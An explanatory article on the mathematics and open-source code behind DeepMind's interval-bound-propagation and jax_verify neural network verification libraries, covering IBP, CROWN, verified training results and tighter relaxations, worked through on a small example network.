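# DeepMind's interval-bound-propagation and jax_verify: open-source code for neural network verification

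## The two codebases and the mathematics they share

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output has a required property for every input in some set. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released two open-source libraries for it. The first, interval-bound-propagation, appeared in 2018 and runs on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. The second, jax_verify, appeared in 2020 and uses JAX, a later Google framework that can take apart and transform ordinary Python functions. Both came from a group led by Pushmeet Kohli. The group was called "Robust and Verified Deep Learning" when *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) set out its programme, and a 2021 Los Alamos National Laboratory talk abstract, *Neural Network Verification*, calls it the Robust and Verified AI team.

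The *interval-bound-propagation* library trains a new network from a dataset. Its README, Google DeepMind's *Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describes a training script and a set of pretrained image classifiers whose robustness can be proved with little computation. *jax_verify* analyzes a network the user already has. The user supplies the network and a range of inputs, picks one of many algorithms, and gets back bounds on the network's outputs. Both libraries propagate bounds through a network layer by layer, and most of the ideas they use come from two methods for doing so, interval bound propagation (IBP) and CROWN.

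The standard example of a property worth proving is robustness to small changes in the input. Kohli and colleagues show a photograph of a sloth that a classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. The classifier labels a second version a race car, also with more than 99% confidence, even though no pixel differs by more than 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1. Running a classifier on an ordinary test set is a poor way to find such failures, because it measures average behaviour on one particular collection of images.

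### The verification problem

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, state the problem this way. A network turns an input x into a vector z of raw scores, one per class. A specification is an inequality

c·z + d ≤ 0

that must hold for every input within a perturbation radius ε of x, meaning that no single input value moves by more than ε. For a classifier, c subtracts the score of the correct class from the score of some wrong class, and d is zero. There is one such inequality for each wrong class, and if all of them hold, no permitted change to the image can lift a wrong label above the right one. Put differently, verification asks for the largest value that c·z + d can reach over the permitted inputs, and whether that value stays at or below zero.

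An obvious approach is to search for the largest value. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random permitted input, takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error, pulls the input back if it has moved beyond ε, and repeats. Finding a violation proves the specification false, but failing to find one shows very little, because the search climbs to a nearby peak and may miss a higher one elsewhere. Gowal and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on a handwritten "eight" with ε at 0.1. They ran 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an eight. Exhaustive search then found an image within the same radius that the network classified as a "two".

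PGD finds a lower bound on the maximum, while a verifier computes a guaranteed upper bound. If that upper bound is at or below zero, the specification holds and no attack can violate it.

A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a false specification, and *complete* if, given enough time, it can also prove or disprove every specification. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns "don't know" because the specification may be true but the computed bound is too loose to prove it. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls this a false alarm, since the loose bound allows an apparent counterexample that no real input produces. IBP and CROWN are sound but incomplete.

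This soundness assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* proposes rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that rounding errors can only widen the bounds. Ordinary tensor code rounds to the nearest number instead. *InTAct* (2025), which applies interval arithmetic to continual learning, treats errors of this size as negligible next to the noise in a network's activations. That seems reasonable when a bound clears zero by a wide margin, but a bound of minus one ten-millionth is strictly speaking not a proof, because rounding error could have changed its sign.

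A network small enough to check by hand shows how the methods differ. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1], so the central input is (0, 0) and ε is 1. Its two hidden units compute z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Each then passes through a ReLU, the commonest nonlinearity in such networks, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the sum:

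y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The true maximum is 2. The output is 2·x1 when both units are positive and x1 + x2 or x1 − x2 when only one is, and none of these can exceed 2 on the permitted inputs. So the claims "output below 3.5" and "output below 2.5" are both true. In the notation above, c is 1, and d is −3.5 for the first claim and −2.5 for the second.

### Interval bound propagation

IBP encloses the values at each layer in a box, with one lower and one upper bound per unit, and computes each layer's box from the previous layer's using only two rules.

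The first covers affine layers, those of the form Wz + b, which include fully connected and convolutional layers. Describe the incoming box by its centre μ and its radius r, so that unit j has the value μ_j + δ_j with δ_j somewhere between −r_j and r_j. Output i of the layer is then (Wμ + b)_i plus the sum of W_ij·δ_j over all j. That sum is largest when every δ_j sits at the end of its range that matches the sign of its weight, and there it equals the sum of |W_ij|·r_j. The box therefore moves by a simple rule:

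μ → Wμ + b, r → |W|r

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. Gowal and colleagues prefer this form because it takes two matrix multiplications, where working directly with lower and upper limits takes four.

The second rule covers any activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid. The smallest input gives the smallest output and the largest input gives the largest, so applying the function to both input limits gives the output limits.

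In the example, the input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). Both rows of |W| are (1, 1), so each hidden unit has bounds [−2, 2]. ReLU changes these to [0, 2], and the final sum has bounds [0, 4]. With an upper bound of 4, IBP can't prove either claim.

Each step was exact on its own. Unit z1 can reach 2 at the input (1, 1), and z2 can reach 2 at (1, −1). No input does both, but a box records only the range of each unit, so IBP adds the two ranges without accounting for the inputs the units share. This is a general weakness of interval arithmetic, known as the dependency problem. *InTAct* illustrates it with x − x for x in [0, 1], which interval arithmetic puts in [−1, 1] although the answer is always 0.

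Gowal and colleagues recover some of the lost precision at the last layer. Suppose a hidden unit h lies in [0, 2], the correct class scores h + 1 and a wrong class scores h. Bounded separately, the correct score could be as low as 1 and the wrong one as high as 2, so a misclassification seems possible. Subtracting the correct score's formula from the wrong one's before applying the limits on h gives −1 for every h, which rules it out. Folding the vector c into the final layer's weights does this subtraction with almost no extra computation, but it doesn't account for dependencies in earlier layers.

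Some of the loss is unavoidable. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any network classifying as few as three points, there is a true specification over those points that interval analysis cannot establish. They proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer, like the example here. For any radius below 1, there is a set of points, spaced 2 apart, that no such network can classify in a way that intervals prove robust at that radius. Neither result rules out training a network so that its boxes stay tight on the data that matter, which is what the first library tries to do.

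### Linear relaxation and the CROWN backward pass

To keep track of shared inputs, a verifier has to propagate formulas instead of the numbers that IBP propagates. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) did this by passing expressions such as x + 2y forward through the layers. However, a formula stops being linear once it passes through a ReLU. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which handles this by replacing each ReLU with a pair of straight lines that enclose it.

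Let a unit's value z lie between limits l and u before the ReLU. If l is at least 0, the ReLU just returns z; if u is at most 0, it returns 0. Both cases are already linear and lose nothing. The trouble comes from *unstable* units, those with l < 0 < u. For these CROWN uses

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the endpoints of the ReLU's graph over [l, u]. Because the ReLU is convex, its graph never rises above this line. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, so it stays on or below the graph.

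CROWN then works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it starts with the output as a weighted sum of ReLUs. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each that has a negative weight with its lower line, because a negative weight turns a lower limit into an upper one. The resulting expression is linear in that layer's values z. Each z is an affine function of the previous layer's ReLUs, so CROWN substitutes that function and collects terms to get a weighted sum of those ReLUs. It repeats the procedure until only the inputs are left, in an expression a·x + k. The largest value of this expression over the permitted inputs can be calculated without a search. It is a·x₀ + k plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a, where x₀ is the unperturbed input. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*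 (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) compares the process to backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, with coefficients of bounds passed back through the network instead of derivatives.

In the example both hidden units have l = −2 and u = 2, so each upper line is (z + 2)/2, and

y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2.

The two x2 terms cancel, which cannot happen with box bounds. Since x1 is at most 1, the upper bound is 3. CROWN therefore proves "output below 3.5" but not "output below 2.5". The remaining excess of 1 comes from the lines used to bound each unit. For example, at the input (1, 1), the second unit receives 0 and outputs 0, but its upper line allows 1.

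The lower bounds depend on the choice of α. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. In the example, this rule gives α = 1 for both units, so y ≥ 2·x1 and the lower bound is −2. IBP's lower bound is 0, the true minimum. Setting α = 0 would also have given 0, and Xu and colleagues note that this choice makes the relaxation provably tighter than IBP's box. CROWN is therefore not always tighter than IBP, although it is commonly said to be. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that CROWN certified far fewer images than IBP on whole classifiers trained with IBP. jax_verify's *API Reference* includes a function that takes the better of the bounds from IBP and Fast-Lin, a relative of CROWN that gives both lines the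 same slope.

Linear bounds tend to give tighter upper bounds than IBP on networks without such training. Xu and colleagues give an example with two hidden layers of two units each and a radius of 2. IBP gives an upper bound of 32 on the network's output, and linear bounds reduce it to about 24.3.

### What each bound costs

IBP computes two numbers per unit where the network computes one, so it takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

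A single CROWN backward pass also takes little computation, but drawing the lines requires l and u for every hidden unit. In the example, IBP gave those limits exactly because only one affine layer separated the hidden units from the inputs. In a deeper network, IBP's inner limits are loose. Full CROWN computes better ones by treating each hidden unit in turn as if it were the output and running a backward pass from there. For m layers of n units, Zhang and colleagues put the total at order m²n³ operations. Running such a network on one input takes order mn², so full CROWN takes more operations by a factor that grows like mn, the number of units. In their 2018 experiments, certifying one input to a network of more than 10,000 units took about a minute on one processor core. At that rate, certifying the 10,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST test set would take about a week. CROWN-IBP, a hybrid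 in both libraries, reduces the computation by taking the inner limits from IBP and running the backward pass only from the output.

Proving "output below 2.5" takes a complete method. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how current verifiers do this with *branch and bound*. When linear bounds fail, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each separately. In this example, the first split is on the sign of z1. If z1 ≤ 0, the first ReLU contributes nothing and the output is at most 2. If z1 ≥ 0, the first ReLU is exactly z1, but the linear upper bound on the second still allows an output of 3, so this case needs a second split, on the sign of z2. If z2 ≥ 0, the output is 2·x1, and if z2 ≤ 0, it is x1 + x2. Both are at most 2, so the output is below 2.5 in all three cases.

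Two unstable units allow at most four combinations of signs, and each further unstable unit doubles that maximum. *Reluplex* (2017), named after an exact solver for ReLU networks, showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst cases. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proved that the problem is still coNP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output, as in the example. Good solvers avoid most of the splitting. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that Reluplex first sets the ReLU constraints aside and uses the linear part of the problem to work out which units are always on or always off. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that Reluplex can need several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation of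 one input to a network with 300 hidden units.

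## interval-bound-propagation: code for training networks that can be verified

Google DeepMind's repository record (2018) for this small library lists 14 commits, eight by Sven Gowal, five by Robert Stanforth and one by Louise Deason. The repository dates from 23 November 2018 and was last changed on 20 December 2019, more than six years ago. Seven people have opened issues, but nobody has sent a pull request, GitHub's form for proposing a change to the code. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone reuse and modify the code.

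The code builds its networks with TensorFlow and Sonnet, DeepMind's library of neural-network components. The README describes two scripts. With one command, `train.py` trains a small classifier of handwritten digits at a perturbation radius of 0.3, and `eval.py` evaluates a trained network at any radius the user chooses. The README also links to nine checkpoints, files of trained weights that others can download and test. The code supports three papers, two on images and one on text.

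### Training on the worst case

Interval bounds on an ordinary network are usually too loose to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues put the bounds into the training objective, so that training adjusts the weights until the bounds are tight. IBP suits this because it takes little compute and gradients can pass through its arithmetic as they do through the network itself. The group also published the work at ICCV, a computer vision conference, as *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019).

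For each training image, IBP gives a range for every class score, or logit. The method turns these ranges into *worst-case logits*: the correct class gets its lower limit and every other class gets its upper limit. Suppose the correct score lies in [2, 5] and two wrong scores lie in [−1, 1.5] and [0, 3]. The worst-case logits are 2, 1.5 and 3. The third class wins, so IBP cannot verify the image, even if no real input produces that combination of scores. The training loss is

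L = κ·ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(ẑ, y)

where z holds the ordinary logits, ẑ the worst-case logits and y the correct label. The function ℓ is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The first term measures how well the network fits the data, the second how far it is from satisfying the specification, and κ sets the balance.

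Cross-entropy grows whenever the correct score falls or a wrong score rises. The second term is therefore an upper bound on the loss that any permitted perturbation can cause, and reducing it also pushes down the true worst case. Adversarial training, the usual alternative, trains on the worst image that a PGD search finds, which gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

Two refinements tighten the second term. One merges the last layer with the specification, and the other uses cross-entropy instead of the softplus loss of some earlier work. Gowal and colleagues tested both on MNIST at a radius of 0.4 and reported the median verified error over ten runs. Verified error is the share of test images that the verifier fails to prove correct. For the small network, it was 30.09% with neither refinement, 26.21% with merging alone, 25.67% with cross-entropy alone and 24.94% with both. For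 the large network, merging made almost no difference when cross-entropy was already used (16.39% against 16.33%), presumably because a bigger network has more freedom to adapt its weights to the bounds.

The schedule matters far more than either refinement. κ starts at 1, so that the network first learns the ordinary task, and then falls to 0.5 or 0, while ε rises slowly from zero to its target. At the target ε, an untrained network's intervals widen from layer to layer until the worst-case logits are useless for training. Without the gradual rise in ε, no network in the MNIST experiment trained at all, and the best reached 11.35% accuracy, the same as labeling every test image a 1.

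The target radius in training can also exceed the test radius. For MNIST at a test radius of 0.3, training at 0.4 gave the best results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Gowal and colleagues trained at a radius 10% above the test radius.

### What IBP training achieved

To compare methods fairly, Gowal and colleagues measured verified error with mixed-integer programming (MIP), a complete method, rather than relying on IBP. They gave the solver up to ten minutes per image. If it ran out of time, they tried a looser linear program, and if that also failed, they counted the image as an error.

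IBP lowered verified error on MNIST at 0.3 to 8.05%, from a previous best of 19.32%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where each colour value may change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, its reported verified error was 67.96%, against a previous best of 78.22%, though this comparison later needed correcting. The exception was CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where IBP's error of 49.98% was higher than the 46.11% achieved by Eric Wong and colleagues with a method that trains on linear relaxations.

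These guarantees reduce ordinary accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network for 8/255 misclassifies 50.51% of unperturbed test images, compared with 16.66% for the same architecture with normal training. The loss was larger on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, which Gowal and colleagues shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. At a radius of 1/255, their network had 84.04% ordinary error and 93.87% verified error, meaning that it provably gave the right answer for about 6 images in 100. This is better than random guessing, which would have 99.9% error, and Gowal and colleagues knew of no earlier formal guarantee on ImageNet for perturbations of this kind.

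Speed was IBP's clearest advantage. For the small MNIST network on one graphics card, a pass through the training set took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven PGD steps, and two minutes with Wong and colleagues' method. IBP's speed let the group train a network with 230,000 hidden units, while they could not scale Wong and colleagues' method to that size.

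IBP's bounds are surprisingly tight on the MNIST network for radius 0.3. IBP alone gives a verified error of 8.21%, against 8.05% from the exact solver, so it verifies nearly all the images the exact solver can, with less computation. Training produced weights that make the bounds tight enough on these images. The match is worse at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP gives 55.88% and the exact solver 49.98%, so about 6% of the test images are provable but not verified by IBP.

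Training for this tightness reduces the network's capacity. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their IBP networks were very sparse, with most weights near zero, and concluded that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent. Larger networks compensate, but their intervals are more likely to explode early in training. The appendix suggests using a tighter, slower relaxation in the first stages and IBP afterwards.

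### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues built that remedy, CROWN-IBP, which combines IBP's inner limits with a CROWN pass from the output. Huan Zhang did part of the work as an intern at DeepMind, and Gowal and Stanforth are among his co-authors. For a classifier with ten classes, the CROWN pass takes at most about ten times as much computation as running the network. In practice, CROWN-IBP training took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP training. On one mid-sized MNIST network, training took 6 minutes with IBP, 16 minutes with CROWN-IBP and almost 10 hours with Wong and colleagues' method.

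The loss keeps the form that Gowal and colleagues used, but its second term now depends on a blend of two lower bounds on the margin, the amount by which the correct score exceeds each wrong one:

(1 − β)·(IBP bound) + β·(CROWN-IBP bound)

Both bounds are valid, so any weighted average of them is too. Training starts with β at 1 and lowers it to 0 while ε rises. By the time ε reaches its target, training uses only IBP bounds.

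The schedule is meant to get training through its early phase, when the network's IBP bounds are so loose that the second term of the loss gives little useful direction and the optimiser may never find weights that tighten them. CROWN-IBP's bounds are much tighter at that point, which keeps the loss in a reasonable range. Zhang and colleagues tracked the difference between the two bounds during training on one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network and found that it shrank almost to zero.

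Plain IBP gave consistent results when Gowal and colleagues trained their large MNIST network ten times, but it was less stable when Zhang and colleagues varied the architecture. Across eight medium-sized networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with κ falling from 1 to 0.5, the median verified error was similar for the two methods, at 75.59% for IBP and 74.69% for CROWN-IBP. The worst IBP network, however, had an error of 97.93%, compared with 76.66% for the worst CROWN-IBP network, so the hybrid's main benefit in that experiment was to prevent failed runs.

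On the large architecture, it also improved the best results, lowering verified error to 7.02% on MNIST at 0.3 and to 66.94% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With the same κ schedule, it beat Zhang and colleagues' own IBP runs by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points on MNIST and 3 to 4 on CIFAR-10. They also obtained the first verified results on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, with an error of 76.80%.

Zhang and colleagues dropped the tighter bound halfway through training because training on linear relaxations alone works badly at large radii. They followed the weights of one layer in a small MNIST network as ε rose to 0.3. Under Wong and colleagues' method, the weights stopped growing, then shrank once ε passed about 0.2, and verified error climbed. Under CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. They conjecture that the optimiser can always tighten a linear relaxation by making weights smaller, which limits what the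 network can express. IBP, by contrast, amounts to training a second simple ReLU network of the same depth, whose inputs are the lower and upper limits of the image, and optimisers handle such networks well. Zhang and colleagues present this explanation as a guess and call the success of the looser bound an open question. At small radii the tighter bound works better, so for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 they kept β at 1 throughout and reached 46.03%.

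Training at small radii also led to overfitting. One CROWN-IBP network trained on MNIST at radius 0.1 had a verified error of 0.01% on its training images and 5.63% on the test images. A penalty on large weights raised the verified training error to 0.98% and cut the verified test error to 3.60%. A network can evidently memorise robustness around its training examples, as it can memorise their labels.

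### One network, two verifiers

CROWN gives poor results on IBP-trained networks, which matters to anyone who downloads the checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with IBP at a radius of 0.3 and found a verified error of 10.68% using IBP and 65.26% using CROWN. At 0.4, the figures were 16.76% and 99.57%.

Both verifiers are sound, so at most 10.68% of the test images are open to attack at a radius of 0.3. The 65.26% figure is higher because CROWN's bounds are loose on this network. A verified error therefore means little unless the verifier is named with it, and a user who tested an IBP checkpoint with CROWN alone might wrongly conclude that the training had failed.

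The cause appears to be how CROWN chooses its bounding lines. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, a later paper, proves that CROWN with suitable lines is always tighter than IBP. The standard least-area rule for the lower line need not give the best bound at the output. The same paper reports that most units go dead during IBP training, meaning they output zero whatever the input. This fits the sparse filters that Gowal and colleagues saw. A dead unit has the interval [0, 0], which adds no looseness to later layers but also carries no information.

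### From pixels to words

A word can't be changed by a small numerical amount, so text needs a different kind of perturbation. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a text classifier's prediction stays the same after up to δ words are replaced with synonyms or up to δ characters are mistyped. Huang and colleagues describe the work as the first to bring verification and verifiable training to language processing. The repository includes the paper's code as a sentiment analysis example.

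When changes are discrete, one can in principle try every case. For the short sentence "you 've seen them a million times .", Huang and colleagues count 2,951 variants with up to three typos, if each typo must come from hitting a nearby key. The number of variants grows exponentially with δ, the maximum number of typos, so they looked for a region that contains all the variants and that intervals can enclose.

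The network represents each word or character by a fixed list of numbers, its embedding, and a sentence by these embeddings laid end to end. A box around all the variants of a sentence would be sound but very loose, because a box that allows a change at any one position also allows changes at every position at once.

Huang and colleagues used a *simplex* instead, a region spanned by a set of corner points. Let x₀ be the original sentence and p₁ to p_M the sentences that differ from it by one substitution. For δ = 1, the corners are x₀ and p₁ to p_M, and the region contains every weighted average of them. For larger δ, each corner other than x₀ moves δ times as far out:

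x₀ + δ·(p_m − x₀)

An example with two typos shows why this is enough. Suppose one typo changes x₀ by a and the other changes it by b. They affect different positions, so the sentence with both typos is x₀ + a + b. This point is halfway between x₀ + 2a and x₀ + 2b, which are both corners when δ is 2. The same averaging works for any number of substitutions up to δ, so M + 1 corners cover an exponentially large set of sentences.

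A linear function on such a region takes its largest and smallest values at corners, so it is enough to run every corner through the first layer and record each unit's lowest and highest values. Ordinary IBP computes the bounds from the second layer on. The region also contains points that correspond to no sentence, such as mixtures of two words, so the method is sound but incomplete.

Huang and colleagues tested synonyms and typos on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and only typos on AG News, a set of news articles. They trained shallow convolutional networks with δ at 3, lowered κ from 1 to 0.25, and tested with δ from 1 to 6. They compared this training with normal training, training on randomly altered sentences, and adversarial training. Exhaustive search revealed the weakness of adversarial training, as the exact solver had revealed the weakness of PGD on images. Huang and colleagues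 report that verifiable training greatly raised verified accuracy with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

The guarantee covers only the substitutions on the list, not paraphrases. The method also assumes that a word has the same embedding in every sentence. The construction would not work with embeddings that depend on context, because one substitution could then change the embedding at every position.

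### The released networks and the missing loss term

The README lists the accuracy of each image checkpoint. Subtracting from 100% gives error rates that one can set beside those in the papers.

| Test set and radius | Training | Verified error, README | Verified error, paper | Exact solver, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 8.21% | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.88% | 55.88% | 49.98% |
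| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 68.44% | 68.44% | 67.96% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CROWN-IBP | 6.68% | 7.02% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.03% | 46.03% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 66.70% | 66.94% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CROWN-IBP | 76.92% | 76.80% | – |

All the README's figures use IBP bounds except the one for the CROWN-IBP network at 2/255. That network was trained on CROWN-IBP bounds to the end, so it is also tested with them, using an option in `eval.py`. The IBP rows match the papers' IBP figures exactly. Most CROWN-IBP rows differ from the published figures by a few tenths of a point in either direction, which suggests that the CROWN-IBP files come from different training runs.

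The README's figures for accuracy under attack are less comparable with the paper's because they come from a 20-step PGD attack, whereas Gowal and colleagues used 200 steps and ten restarts. The README's weaker attack makes the networks look more robust. On the MNIST network for 0.3, it succeeds on 3.97% of images, while the paper's attack succeeds on 6.12%.

The IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a more serious problem. In a note to their results, Zhang and colleagues report that Gowal and colleagues told them directly that reaching a verified error of 68.44% required an extra PGD adversarial training loss. Without it, the verified error is 73.52% with IBP bounds, or 72.91% with the exact methods. Gowal and colleagues did not include the extra term in their published loss formula or in the training settings in their appendix.

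This weakens one of the paper's main claims, because plain IBP improves on the earlier 78.22% by about 5 points instead of 10. The ICCV version also lists 73.33% from earlier DeepMind work by Dvijotham and colleagues, at the slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255, and plain IBP barely improves on that. The correction doesn't affect the MNIST results. Zhang and colleagues reran those experiments with the original settings and the same code base, and their results matched.

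The README's figure for this checkpoint is also 68.44%, so the file almost certainly holds the network trained with the extra loss. Its verified error is still valid, because a proof about fixed weights does not depend on how they were trained, and anyone can check it by rerunning `eval.py`. That check does not establish whether a similar network can be trained from the published description.

Consumer graphics cards can give nearly the same results as Google's TPU chips. Gowal and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on 32 TPU cores for 3,200 passes through the data, and Zhang and colleagues did the same to keep the comparison fair. Zhang and colleagues also repeated their CROWN-IBP run for 8/255 on four consumer graphics cards. It took about 25 hours and gave a verified error of 67.11%, compared with 66.94% on the TPUs.

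## jax_verify: one interface to many verification algorithms

DeepMind released jax_verify together with two new verification algorithms, as Analytics India Magazine's *DeepMind Introduces Two New Neural Network Verification Algorithms & A Library* reported. A call looks like this:

`output_bounds = jax_verify.interval_bound_propagation(network_fn, input_bounds)`

To use CROWN instead, the user changes only the function's name, to `crown_bound_propagation`. According to the *jax_verify* README, `network_fn` can be any JAX function.

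### How the library reads a network

*Using JAX to accelerate our research* (Budden and Hessel, 2020) attributes DeepMind's move to JAX largely to its function transformations. Given a Python function, JAX can produce a new function that computes its gradient, a version that runs on a whole batch of data, or one compiled for a graphics card. Each transformation works on the function's *primitives*, the basic operations, such as addition or multiplication, that make it up. JAX's documentation describes a transformation as a different interpretation of those primitives, in which the program keeps its structure but operates on something other than plain numbers. To compute derivatives, it operates on numbers paired with their rates of change, and in jax_verify it operates on bounds.

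JAX can call a function with abstract values, which JAX's guide to primitives describes as having a shape and a number type but no content. The call produces an ordered list of the primitives that the function applies. jax_verify goes through this list and applies a bounding rule in place of each operation. For the earlier example, ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the list consists of an addition, a subtraction, two ReLUs and a final addition. Applying IBP's rules in that order gives the same bounds as the calculation by hand.

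Most of the interval rules are the two from the first section. Products of two uncertain quantities need another. If x is at least x_l and y is at least y_l, then (x − x_l)(y − y_l) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

xy ≥ y_l·x + x_l·y − x_l·y_l.

Three similar inequalities, known as McCormick inequalities, complete the enclosure. Networks with uncertain weights need this rule because they multiply those weights by uncertain inputs.

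With this design, users don't have to rewrite a network in a verifier's own layer format. Adding an algorithm is also easier, because it takes rules for primitives rather than for whole architectures. The library can't handle literally "any JAX function", though, because JAX cannot trace Python code that branches on the value of an input, and the library can't bound a primitive that has no rule.

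The one-line interface also covers only the methods that propagate bounds. jax_verify's linear programming function needs an objective and returns a single optimal value, and the semidefinite solver described below needs a mathematical description of the problem.

### From intervals to exact search

On the running example, whose true range is [0, 2], the methods give these bounds:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
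|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 | 4 |
| Fast-Lin | −1 | 3 |
| CROWN and CROWN-IBP | −2 | 3 |
| Triangle linear program | 0 | 3 |
| Mixed-integer encoding | 0 | 2 |

Fast-Lin and CROWN differ only in the linear lower bound they use for each ReLU. The library also implements Xu and colleagues' forward linear bounds, which carry a lower and an upper linear function of the input from layer to layer. One forward pass bounds every unit, but each function needs a coefficient for every input value, or 784 for an MNIST digit.

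The next step up is a linear program that Ehlers proposed in 2017, known as Planet after his verifier. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output h, CROWN picks one lower line for h. The linear program keeps both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, together with CROWN's upper line. These three lines form a triangle around the ReLU's graph. A solver then maximizes the network's output subject to the constraints on all units at once. In the example, it can choose x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which makes both hidden inputs 1, and set both hidden outputs to 1.5, the highest value the triangle allows at that input, so the upper bound stays at 3.

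jax_verify generates the constraints and passes them to CVXPY, a general Python package for convex optimisation. The documentation of jax_verify warns that this is slow. The library defines the constraints one element at a time, because writing a convolution as a single matrix multiplication would be inefficient, and CVXPY takes a long time to set up so many constraints.

The mixed-integer encoding adds a variable a to each unstable ReLU that must be 0 or 1, and replaces the upper line with two constraints:

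h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The output must be 0 when a = 0 and z when a = 1, so the unit behaves exactly like a ReLU and the solver finds the true maximum of 2. If a can be fractional, the best choice of a gives the triangle's upper line again, and the maximum rises to 3. The difference comes entirely from requiring a to be a whole number, which can also make the search exponentially long.

### Solving the linear program faster

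Linear programs of this kind can take enormous amounts of computing. Bunel, Hinder and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems*, cite an earlier study that spent 22 CPU-years on them. Their own method keeps the triangle and changes the variables. Each ReLU's output lies somewhere between the true value and the upper line, so they write it as

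h = (1 − θ)·ReLU(z) + θ·u(z − l)/(u − l), with θ between 0 and 1.

Once the input and every θ are fixed, a forward pass computes all the other values, which always satisfy the constraints. The solver gets gradients by backpropagation, and after each step it only has to move the inputs and the θs back into their ranges. In the example, setting both θs to 0 gives the network itself, which has a maximum of 2. Setting both to 1 gives x1 + 2, which has a maximum of 3. Bunel and colleagues note that fixing every θ at 0 turns the verifier into an ordinary gradient attack.

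The new problem is not convex, so gradient steps could get stuck. Bunel and colleagues proved that this can happen only where a unit's lower and upper limits meet, and they give a variant that escapes such points. The plain version never reached such a point in the experiment where they tracked this. The method also produces a guaranteed bound at each step, so the user can stop early.

On CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training, the solver was 3 to 50 times faster than DeepVerify, an earlier DeepMind solver for the same relaxation. On a network with 46,912 hidden ReLUs, it took 0.175 seconds per bound, while DeepVerify took 1.1 seconds. CVXPY took 13 or 170 seconds, depending on the solver behind it, on a network with only 100 hidden units, and Bunel and colleagues found it infeasible for larger networks.

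The triangle relaxation was fast, but its bounds were still loose. A proof requires an upper bound of zero or less, and on the largest ReLU network its average upper bound was about 1.5 million, compared with 2.4 million for IBP.

### SDP-FO: verifying networks not trained for it

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, replaced the triangle with something tighter. They describe each ReLU by three constraints:

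h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) ≤ 0.

The first two constraints make h and h − z non-negative, and the third forces one of them to be zero. Together they describe a ReLU exactly. Precision is lost only in the next step, which relaxes the quadratic problem to make it solvable.

The running example shows what the quadratic constraints add. Call the hidden outputs h1 and h2, their sum s (the network's output) and their difference d. Adding the two quadratic constraints and rearranging gives

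(s − x1)² + (d − x2)² ≤ x1² + x2².

The right-hand side is at most 2, so s can exceed x1 by at most √2. Since x1 is at most 1, the output is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This proves that the output is below 2.5, which the linear program could not do, and requires no splitting into cases.

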